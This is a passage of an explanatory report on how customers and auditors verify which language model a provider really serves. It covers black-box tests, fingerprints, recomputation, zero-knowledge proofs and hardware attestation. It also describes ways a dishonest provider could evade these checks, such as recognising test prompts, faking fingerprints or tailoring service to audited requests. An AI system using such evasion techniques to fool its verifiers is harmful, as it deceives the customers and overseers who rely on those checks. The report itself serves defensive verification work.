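Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 ordinary endpoints (each is one model offered by one service). No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 7%. They also tested swaps in which 10% of the answers came from another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the closest Qwen substitute 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. It detected the main Gemma substitute 89% of the time with short answers and 100% with long ones. Model equality testing and the ranking test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the 10% swaps on which they were tried. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

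These results are impressive for the price, but they depend heavily on where the substitute model is hosted and which configurations the test treats as honest. The Qwen substitute that API-TAIL caught 69% of the time came from an outside host. Long answers from the same model on its developer's own platform escaped detection completely at a 10% swap and almost completely at 25%, probably because the platform uses different default settings. When the list of honest configurations left out penalty settings, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. In at least 79% of audits, it also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, although that provider may well run the right model.

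### Closed models have no reference copy

API-TAIL and the ranking test need the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-5. If the suspect is a reseller, the tester can use the maker's official service as the reference instead. Testers then often rely on fingerprints, which are prompts chosen because different models answer them differently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and flagged none of the 16 honest controls.

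Models are also bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random digits and strings and use these biases to identify the model. If they already have samples from the substitute model, they can estimate the share of swapped requests to within four percentage points. But their method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which they attribute to real differences in quantization and software. A customer can therefore conclude from a flag that two services differ, but not that either provider committed fraud.

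When the company being checked is the maker of a closed model, outsiders have no independent reference to compare its answers with. A customer can save answers and compare them with next month's, which may reveal that the model has changed but not whether it was the advertised one originally.

### The audit of shadow APIs

The most detailed field test so far is *Real Money, Fake Models*, a March 2026 audit of "shadow APIs", its term for undocumented resellers of closed models. The researchers started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched elsewhere for the same web addresses and found more services, bringing the total to 17, which 187 academic papers had used. They chose three popular ones, tested eight models on each between September and December 2025, and compared the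 results with those from the official services.

Some endpoints did well, with one service scoring on average only 2.6 percentage points below the official one in mathematics and science. But on MedQA, a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through all three resellers. In the fingerprint tests, 11 of the 24 endpoints resembled another model more than the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model poorly. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

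To check the fingerprints, the researchers built six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The method wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 genuine endpoints, not 11. However, the three substitutions copied swaps that the researchers already suspected, so they were probably easier to detect than whatever else resellers do.

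Individual matches may also be wrong. The model identified as GLM-4-9B scored only two to eight points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which would be remarkable for a model with nine billion weights. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but it seems at least as likely that the fingerprint was mistaken or that a mixture of models was answering.

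All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the fingerprint test despite very poor medical scores. The researchers guess that the resellers used the genuine model but cut back its "thinking", the reasoning it does before answering, to save money. A service can therefore use the right model and still perform much worse. The audit covers only three services over four months, and it cannot show what any operator intended.

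### Passing the test while cheating

A dishonest provider can recognise well-known exam questions. It can also recognise repeated prompts and requests for random digits, because few ordinary customers send them. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. avoid this by sending natural prompts, each only once. Even then, a provider could give every new account the genuine model for the first month.

Fingerprints can also be faked. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, an attack that trains a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a better one. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to customers was reliable against a provider determined to cheat. Stronger checks, such as zero-knowledge proofs, hardware attestation or recomputing answers with a method like DiFR, require the provider's help.

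### Rerouting and degraded service at large providers

Large providers have also changed what customers get without clearly telling them, though none of the cases below came to light through a statistical test. In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that OpenAI was moving some emotional conversations to a different model. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* identifies the evidence as technical data from the app. OpenAI had mentioned a safety routing system in a blog post weeks earlier, but The Decoder reported that the company did not notify users when a switch happened. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system switched models message by message and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

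A product's name may refer to several models. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a set of models behind a router that chooses between them. For such a product, P_spec has to include the router's choices, which outsiders don't know.

In February 2026, a programmer using OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had become slower and turned on its logs. The programmer expected GPT-5.3-Codex, but a log entry in the programmer's post, *Ask HN* (2026), names GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. A safety measure probably caused the switch. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex sends requests that look like hacking to GPT-5.2, and by April it displayed a notice when it did so. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may affect legitimate security work. The programmer could find the switch only because OpenAI's software recorded the model's name correctly.

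Other failures were accidental. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed weeks of worse answers from Claude that August and September to infrastructure bugs. One bug sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a tester sending 200 requests would have hit the bug once or twice and almost certainly noticed nothing. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, a negative claim that customers cannot confirm.

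A second run of complaints, in spring 2026, was about the coding tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product around the model caused the problems. The model's weights and the API were not involved, so a customer who tested the API during those weeks would have found no problem while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

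DeepSeek announced its substitution in advance. From 14 September 2026, it answered requests for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). DeepSeek said the new model did better on the company's own tests. But software that asked for V4 Pro kept working without changes, so a business that missed the announcement could keep telling its customers that V4 Pro wrote the answers.

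## Recomputing an answer or proving it cryptographically

With a black-box test, a verifier infers which model is running from samples of its answers. A verifier who holds a copy of the weights can check more directly, by running the same prompt through the copy and comparing the results. If the provider keeps its weights secret, it can attach to an answer a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights. Both methods can catch substitutions that are too subtle for a black-box test, but they require much more from the provider.

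### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The randomness in a model's choice of tokens is easy to control. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so two computers with the same seed get the same numbers. A verifier can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token.

A recomputed answer may still differ from the original because of rounding. Chips store most of a model's numbers as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds another 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large model adds up billions of numbers for every token. The order depends partly on how many requests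 the chip is processing together, so other people's use of the service can change a customer's answer.

These differences are tiny and usually matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batch size alone changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens at temperature zero across five open models. But one changed token can change the rest of an answer. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 0.48% per token on a set of mathematics problems, which gives a 300-token answer about a 76% chance of diverging somewhere.

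Providers can remove these rounding differences with software that always adds numbers in the same order, but it runs more slowly. Chu and colleagues reduce the slowdown by repeating the calculation only when the top two tokens have close scores, which happened in 19% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B. A verifier with the same chips and software could then demand an exact match. But real services use several kinds of chip and a lot of custom software, so most verifiers need a test that allows for the rounding differences an honest provider would produce.

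### DiFR: checking tokens against a shared seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a test of this kind, called Token-DiFR (the letters stand for "divergence from reference"). It takes advantage of how software commonly picks a token. The model gives every possible token *i* a raw score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The software then draws a random number *g*ᵢ for each token, using the seed, and multiplies it by the temperature *T*. It picks the token with the highest total,

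*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ.

A verifier with the weights, the prompt and the seed can recompute all these totals without generating the answer again. It runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text because the chip can process all the tokens at once. A single changed token also doesn't ruin the comparison, because the verifier's copy predicts each token from the text the provider actually sent.

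At each position, the verifier notes the token *t̂* that its own copy would have picked and compares it with the provider's token *t\**. The score is

δ = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t\**).

If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 5.0 and "Sydney" 1.9, the temperature is 1, and the seed adds 0.2 to Canberra and 1.3 to Sydney. The totals are 5.2 and 3.2, so the verifier expects "Canberra". If the provider sent "Sydney", the score is 2.0, far more than rounding would normally explain. If the totals had been 5.20 and 5.19, the score would have been only 0.01, and rounding could easily have reversed their order.

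The verifier averages the scores over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few outliers cannot dominate the average. It sets the threshold for suspicion by running the same test on machines known to run the model as claimed, covering every type of chip it accepts.

In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, about the length of a long email, the test distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly, giving a batch from the quantized model a higher score than a batch from the honest one more than 99.9% of the time (an AUC above 0.999). That is a large improvement on the black-box tests, which could hardly detect quantization. Within a few thousand tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, the test also detected a wrong seed, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and a coarser way of storing the model's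 working memory. On a larger Qwen model, the temperature change was harder to detect when the honest machines included two generations of chip, because results varied more between the chips.

The shared seed makes the test so sensitive because it usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position, or two or three where rounding affects the result. Otherwise, a provider could send any answer that the model might plausibly have written. The provider does no extra computing but must use a seed that the verifier knows. For open models, a customer can remove even this requirement by sending requests at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect, and replaying the answers on a trusted copy of the model.

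### Comparing activations

A variant called Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally to produce its next token. For each token, the provider compresses thousands of them into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix, and sends the fingerprint along with the answer. The verifier does the same with its own copy of the model and compares the two fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with the same near-perfect accuracy.

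In TOPLOC, an earlier method, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them compactly as a polynomial. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models was too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. Their own fingerprints matched the detection performance of existing methods with 25% to 75% less data.

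But both kinds of fingerprint have a loophole. A provider could let a cheap model write the answer, run the finished text through the genuine model once, and send the activations from that run, which would match perfectly. The fingerprints show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. They also wouldn't reveal a fault in the step that picks tokens, such as the 2025 bug at Anthropic that stopped Claude from choosing the most likely token and put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Token-DiFR checks that step, so a provider could also use it to catch its own bugs.

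Recomputation has a more basic limitation. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the verifier needs the weights, the full text that went into the model and the seed, none of which the customer of a closed model has. An auditor could get them under a confidentiality agreement, or an inspector could rerun work inside the data centre, but customers would then have to trust the auditor or inspector.

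### Commit, prove, verify

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trusted person. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For a given request, it produces a proof that the committed weights lead to the stated output. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer, using the commitment and the text.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation with billions of steps without repeating it. The trick is to turn the calculation into polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 7. The provider encodes all the intermediate results in such a way that certain polynomials are equal if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) can agree at no more than *d* points. A verifier can therefore compare them at one random point, and if there are *q* points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

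*d* / *q*.

With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, the chance that two different polynomials agree at a randomly chosen point is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. The provider must not know the point in advance, or it could build false polynomials that agree there. In practice, the software derives the point from a hash of everything the provider has already fixed, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages. Random masking values hide the model's weights.

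Until recently, producing such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer token by token would take more than 18 days.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from universities and two cryptography companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose an attacker's tampering with answers as well as model substitution, and could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) says regulators could, for example, confirm that a provider's hardware is serving a model, or serving only approved ones.

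The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and the work of proving grows with that smaller number. FlashProve streams the weights from main memory a few layers at a time, so it runs on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, though the computer needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

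Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve accepts, the proof is about 19 megabytes. Checking it on a processor takes about 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

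It reaches that speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Proving a single request takes about a minute, but the speed falls to 17 tokens per second. Proving uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, so a provider that proved every answer would need at least 70 chips for proofs for every chip running the model.

### What one proof covers

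*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows the text in a window of up to 1,024 tokens. The proof establishes that the committed model would choose this token given everything before it, but not that the model wrote that text. This is narrower than the description in news reports, which said FlashProve proves that a reply came from a particular model. The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the text in the window, but the chip proves the choice of only about one token every nine seconds.

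FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but the standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. The looser the standard, the more easily a provider could substitute another model undetected, because the same words often pass under two good models. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, which most chat services use, and an answer that the provider has cut short passes as a valid shorter answer.

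Arithmetic causes another problem, because these proofs work on whole numbers and floating-point results depend on the order of addition. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version, built from weights that a third party had already quantized to 4 bits. On two sets of text, the integer version's top choice differed from that of the ordinary 16-bit model for 6.8% and 9.4% of tokens. If such differences occurred independently, ten consecutive tokens would all match only about half the time, even at the lower rate. Unless a provider serves the integer version or accepts the looser standard, it will often be unable to prove an honest answer.

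Song objects that these failures could also leak information. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay secret, so someone who watched enough successes and failures could learn something about those numbers. This risk matters less for a provider that always serves the integer version.

Sable proves the computation of whole replies, including the random choices and where the reply stops, but it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits open models.

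| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | Every token of the reply |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 110 to 500 MB |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
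| Top choices that differ from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% to 9.4% | 13.7% |

The proving times in the table are not directly comparable, because Sable's baseline is its own integer software and FlashProve's is a fast commercial-style setup with eight chips. The last row also looks worse than it probably is, because two newer Qwen models that Solberg converted to integers scored within two percentage points of the originals on exams in general knowledge and mathematics. The integer model may often choose a different word from the original and still give an equally good answer, but a verifier needs to know which of the two models the proof is about.

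### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic says that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, to prove three properties of the protocol: an honest provider can convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest one almost certainly cannot (soundness), and the provider's proof does not reveal the model's weights (zero knowledge).

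FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean theorems cover only the slow one. The fast program agreed with it on every test proof, which is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the two always agree. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they match the paper's claims.

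The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. The provider has more reason to worry about this than a customer does. A sound verifier rejects any invalid proof that a bug produces, but a bug in the masking could put information about the provider's weights into proofs it gives to strangers.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can check a random sample of answers instead of having every one proved or recomputed. If a share *f* of the answers is false, *n* random checks catch at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if 5% of answers are false, 90 checks catch at least one with about 99% probability, and they work about as well for ten billion answers as for ten thousand. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce 90 proofs in about 15 minutes. If only 0.1% of answers are false, reaching the same probability takes about 4,600 checks,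 or roughly 12 hours on that chip.

The formula holds only if each check covers a whole answer, so FlashProve's default of one token per proof is not enough. The provider must also be unable to tell which answers the verifier will choose. Suppose a provider has used a cheap model all day, and the verifier asks for answers 17, 204 and 951. The provider could run those three prompts through the genuine model, replace the old answers in its records and prove the new ones.

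To prevent this, the provider must commit to all its answers before anyone draws the sample. It can hash each prompt and answer, hash the results in pairs, repeat until a single hash remains, and publish that hash. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any answer in it would change the final hash. With a million answers in the tree, the provider needs only about 20 hashes to show that a given answer was included. Customers should also check that the tree contains the answers they received, because otherwise the provider could fill it with answers it computed honestly but never sent.

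The same approach works inside a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records the steps of the model's calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving time on Llama 2 7B from minutes to milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because the verifier sees only those few paths.

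Song, an independent researcher, combines this kind of sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and checks the ordinary floating-point calculation, so the provider can keep serving its usual model. Each sampled piece must fall within a rounding tolerance that the provider committed to earlier. By default, the system guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation is wrong. That threshold is very generous, but Song argues that realistic cheating would exceed it, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and more than six times as much work.

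The system needs this many samples because a hash of the provider's own commitment selects them, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the commitment until the selection misses every wrong piece. If half of the pieces are wrong, the probability that 105 checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, more than any provider could realistically make, the chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹. The system is still at an early stage, and a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion weights took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip.

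### Connecting the proof to a tested model

A commitment fixes a set of weights but does not show whether they are any good. A provider could publish safety tests of one model, commit to another and then prove that every answer came from the second. Recomputation has the same gap, since the verifier can only check an answer against the weights it was given. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then check whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated, but only if the evaluators had demanded proofs during their tests and published the model's commitment with their results.

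They would also have to keep track of new commitments. A FlashProve commitment runs out after about 16 million requests, and because it hides the weights, nobody can tell by comparing two commitments whether they are to the same model. The provider would have to prove separately that the model is the same.

A proof also provides no evidence about requests outside the set the verifier samples from. A provider could give customers who ask for proofs the service it claims to offer and give everyone else a cheaper one.

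Neither method stops the provider from copying the prompt, and verification may require it to keep more data. FlashProve produces its proofs after the answer, so the provider has to keep the text until the proof is finished. With random sampling, it has to keep every conversation until the verifier has chosen which ones to check. If the verifier recomputes the answers itself, it also needs to read the sampled conversations. A provider that promises zero data retention would have to make an exception for these checks or finish them before it deletes anything.

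## How hardware attestation shows what code is running

Remote attestation avoids the heavy computation that cryptographic proofs require by checking the program instead of the calculation. A processor signs a statement that identifies the program it has loaded, and the program then runs the model normally. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a mathematical proof, but has to trust the company that made the processor.

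The statement is useful only if the machine's owner can't change the program afterwards. The program therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to keep the owner out. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, stops the operating system from reading it and switches off debugging tools. Ordinary encryption can't replace a TEE, because a model needs readable text to work on. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, judged them too immature for AI at this scale.

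### From a secret in the chip to a trusted connection

WhatsApp has AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, that run on Meta's servers in a system called Private Processing. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the attestation in unusual detail. With the names of the components left out, it works like this:

1. Each AMD processor in the system contains its own secret, fused into the chip. A small security processor combines the secret with the version numbers of the chip's built-in software to derive a signing key. Older software gives a different key, so the owner can't reinstall a version with a known hole and pass it off as current.
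2. When a protected virtual machine starts (a virtual machine is a computer simulated inside a larger one), the security processor hashes the core of its operating system and the software that starts it. This hash is the measurement. The measured software contains the hash of the next layer and checks that layer before loading it, so a change further up also shows.
3. A phone opens a connection and sends a random number, called a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for this connection and keeps the private key in protected memory.
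4. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the version numbers, a hash of the new public key, and a hash of a bundle of records that includes the phone's nonce.
5. The phone checks the signature. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of this particular chip, and the WhatsApp app has AMD's root key built in. The phone then checks the software's fingerprints against a published record and sends the message only if everything matches.

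To read the messages anyway, the operator could record a genuine report from an honest machine and replay it from a dishonest one, but the old report would contain the wrong nonce. It could instead pass the phone's nonce to an honest machine, forward the fresh report, and send the phone its own key for encrypting the message. This would fail because the report contains a hash of the honest machine's key. Signing a report with an invented key would also fail, because AMD never certified that key. The operator could still load bad code and let the chip report it accurately, so the protection also depends on comparing the reported fingerprint with the published ones.

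### Why the GPU needs its own attestation

AMD's report covers the main processor, or CPU. Large models do most of their arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), a separate device with its own memory, built-in software and debugging tools. A well-protected CPU could pass a conversation to a GPU that copies its memory to the operator.

NVIDIA therefore built similar protections into its H100 chip. The GPU runs only software that NVIDIA has signed, measures that software at start-up, and signs its own report. In Meta's system, the virtual machine compares this report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. If they match, it opens an encrypted channel to the GPU. The phone relies on the measured code in the virtual machine to check the GPU, which is reasonable as long as somebody has read that code.

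The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links that connect several GPUs when a model is too big for one. Meta argues that the links are too fast to tap easily and that nobody sells equipment for doing it. It is still evaluating hardware that encrypts the links, such as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Until it adopts such hardware, this part of the protection depends on keeping skilled attackers physically away from the machines.

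### What makes a fingerprint useful to outsiders

A valid attestation from a provider's server includes a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the program the server is running. The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. A program that emails every prompt to the provider's marketing department could also produce a valid attestation. Someone outside the company has to examine the program itself to find out what it does.

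Source code is the easiest form of a program to examine, but the chip measures the compiled version, which is what a machine can run. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files with different hashes, because the tools insert dates or folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published source and get the same hash. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the server runs the published source.

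A company can also publish the compiled program. Researchers can then easily confirm its fingerprint, but working out what the program does takes much more skill and time. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative to Google's Private AI Compute, reports that Google published neither for its system and concludes that Google's privacy assurances are difficult to verify.

An operator can publish a good program and still run a different one for a single customer. A transparency log held by a third party makes this much riskier. If every client refuses to connect unless the fingerprint of the server's program is in the log, the operator has to record the bad program's fingerprint publicly before using it. The log doesn't block the program, but researchers can notice the entry and ask to see the code behind it. The log is therefore a deterrent, and it works only if people outside the company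 check it.

### One message through WhatsApp

Suppose that Ana, a WhatsApp user, asks for a summary of 40 unread messages from her family's group chat.

Ana's phone first has to show that it runs the genuine app, without revealing whose phone it is. It gets an anonymous token from Meta, which Meta can later recognise as valid but can't connect to Ana. Meta could still identify Ana by issuing her token with a key that it uses for nobody else. To prevent this, phones get the public keys for checking tokens from Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Ana has to trust Fastly to give everybody the same keys.

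The phone then wraps the request in two layers of encryption and sends it through a relay, which Fastly also runs. Fastly sees Ana's internet address but not her request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, which opens the outer layer, checks the token and picks a server without knowing who is asking. An attacker who controlled one of the servers would therefore find it hard to steer Ana's messages there. This protection relies on Fastly and Meta not combining what they know. For some features, the rest of the traffic goes directly over Meta's own network, so Meta may see the user's address. In those cases, Meta relies on choosing servers at random from a large enough pool and strictly limiting retries.

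The next step is the attested connection, for which Ana relies mainly on AMD. She also relies on Meta, because Meta wrote the app that performs the checks, and a version that skipped them would accept any server. But Meta would have to deliver that version to people's phones, where researchers could analyze it, so it would be harder to hide than a change on a server.

During the same exchange, the phone checks that the fingerprints of the server's software are signed by Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, which keeps the log. Meta says in a footnote that this is "a simple log maintained by a third party", not one built on a Merkle tree. Ana therefore has to trust Cloudflare more than she would if the log provided proof of its consistency. Approvals expire after weeks for the operating system and after months for a model. The phone also checks a list of withdrawn versions, which Meta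 reissues every three hours.

The server that Ana's phone has checked is a coordinator. It checks the attestations of the servers that run the models in much the same way, then sends them the messages. The coordinator has no database, and the model servers don't keep their working memory from one request to the next. Error logs can leave the virtual machines only if they match patterns written into the measured code. All of this depends on the code doing what Meta describes, which Ana can't check herself.

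She can still turn on transparency reports, which are off by default. The app then lets her export the messages it sent, the summary it received, and the attestation reports, AMD certificates and Cloudflare signatures for all the TEEs involved. A researcher could check those signatures without Meta's cooperation. But the app writes the transparency report, so a dishonest app could leave things out.

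### What a valid attestation leaves open

If every check passes, Ana has good evidence that code with the logged fingerprints handled this request. But that code could still have a bug that exposes one user's messages to another. The checks would still pass, because the fingerprint would correctly identify the program with the bug. Meta acknowledges that each virtual machine serves several users, so an intruder who broke into one could reach other people's messages. AMD excludes some attacks from its guarantees, including certain "side-channel" attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from traces left in memory they share. Auditors and attackers have found serious problems with live systems and with the chips themselves.

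Meta also keeps its models and system prompts secret, though it says it will release the servers' programs to "eligible researchers". The log contains fingerprints of the models and prompts, so an outsider could learn that Meta has replaced a model, but not what the new one is like. Meta loads models in a format that can hold only weights, which at least stops anyone from hiding a program in the file.

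The secret prompts matter most when the AI searches the web, as it may when a user asks about the news. The model writes a search query based on the conversation and sends it out of the TEE as readable text, first to Meta's ordinary systems and then to a search engine. No attestation covers what happens to the query after it leaves the TEE. Each request can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, or 500 characters in total. Meta says its prompts minimise what goes into a query, but outsiders can't read those prompts. Users can see every query and can turn off web search.

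An attestation from one server doesn't show how other servers behave. The WhatsApp app requires one for every Private Processing connection, but these attestations don't cover Meta's other AI products. As with cryptographic proofs, a provider could also behave well only towards the customers who ask for attestation.

Copies made outside the TEE are a bigger problem for ordinary businesses. The furniture shop's chat assistant could send customers' questions to an attested server that deletes them immediately, but if the shop's own software saves each question first, any address a customer included stays in the shop's database.

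### Apple and Cohere

Apple's system sends harder requests from iPhones and Macs to Apple's own servers. It closely resembles WhatsApp's, with anonymous credentials, an outside relay and a log. In *Private Cloud Compute*, a post written before the service launched, Apple promised to publish the compiled software of every production version for anyone to inspect, within 90 days of its entry in the log, and to give researchers a simulated server they could run on a Mac. This is more open than releasing programs to eligible researchers, but a flawed version could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could see it. Apple promised source code only for some of the security-critical parts.

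A more basic difference is that Apple makes the chips. Meta would need AMD's help, or a way to break AMD's hardware, to fake an attestation for WhatsApp, whereas Apple issues the certificates for its own servers. To reassure people, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, then checks the server again at the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. This should convince someone who is worried about a burglar or a rogue employee, but anyone who suspects Apple itself has to rely heavily on that observer.

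The AI company Cohere sells an encrypted version of its Model Vault service to businesses. The customer runs a proxy program on its own computers, which checks both the CPU and the GPU before it sends anything. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of the check. If the server has an AMD processor, the proxy examines the CPU evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA service for the GPU. If it has an Intel processor, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed pass that is valid for a few minutes. Intel therefore judges the evidence from its own processor. Customers can ask for proof that the Intel service is running unmodified code, but the proof comes from Intel's own TEEs, so it helps against a rogue operator more than against Intel.

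Cohere states that the code inside its TEEs is open source and reproducibly built, and it publishes signed lists of the expected fingerprints. A customer could compile the source, compare the fingerprint with the list, and confirm that the server runs the same code. Few customers will do this, but one competent outsider is enough to find a mismatch. That outsider should also examine the proxy, since it is Cohere's software too.

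| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the hardware | AMD and NVIDIA | Apple | AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA |
| Who wrote the software that checks it | Meta | Apple | Cohere |
| What the company releases, or has promised to | Programs, to eligible researchers | Programs, to anyone; some source code | Source code and reproducible builds |
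| Where it records approved software | Cloudflare's log | A public log | Signed releases, in a public log |

### Plans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out principles for such a system in June 2025 but did not describe a running service. Their design can protect the customer's text, the model's weights or both, so a model maker could run a model on a cloud company's machines without letting that company copy the weights. They list the customer's ability to verify the code as beneficial but optional. Without that ability, the system might still keep the text confidential, but the customer would have to rely on the model maker's claim that it does.

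In September 2026, Anthropic announced a different kind of protection for its business customers. The scheme, known as EFS, stores their data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Automated monitoring sends its alerts directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Customers control the stored copy, but they would need something like attestation to check what else happens to the text while the model is processing it.

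OpenAI has gone further towards attestation. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the company describes the servers as "attested confidential environments". The product is in alpha and has no price or general release date. An OpenAI job advertisement mentions the same technology for ChatGPT and future consumer devices, which suggests the company may want to use it more widely.

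Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 mentions any published source code, compiled programs or log of fingerprints. OpenAI may be giving these to its test customers privately. If so, those customers can check the servers, and everyone else has to rely on what the customers or OpenAI tell them.

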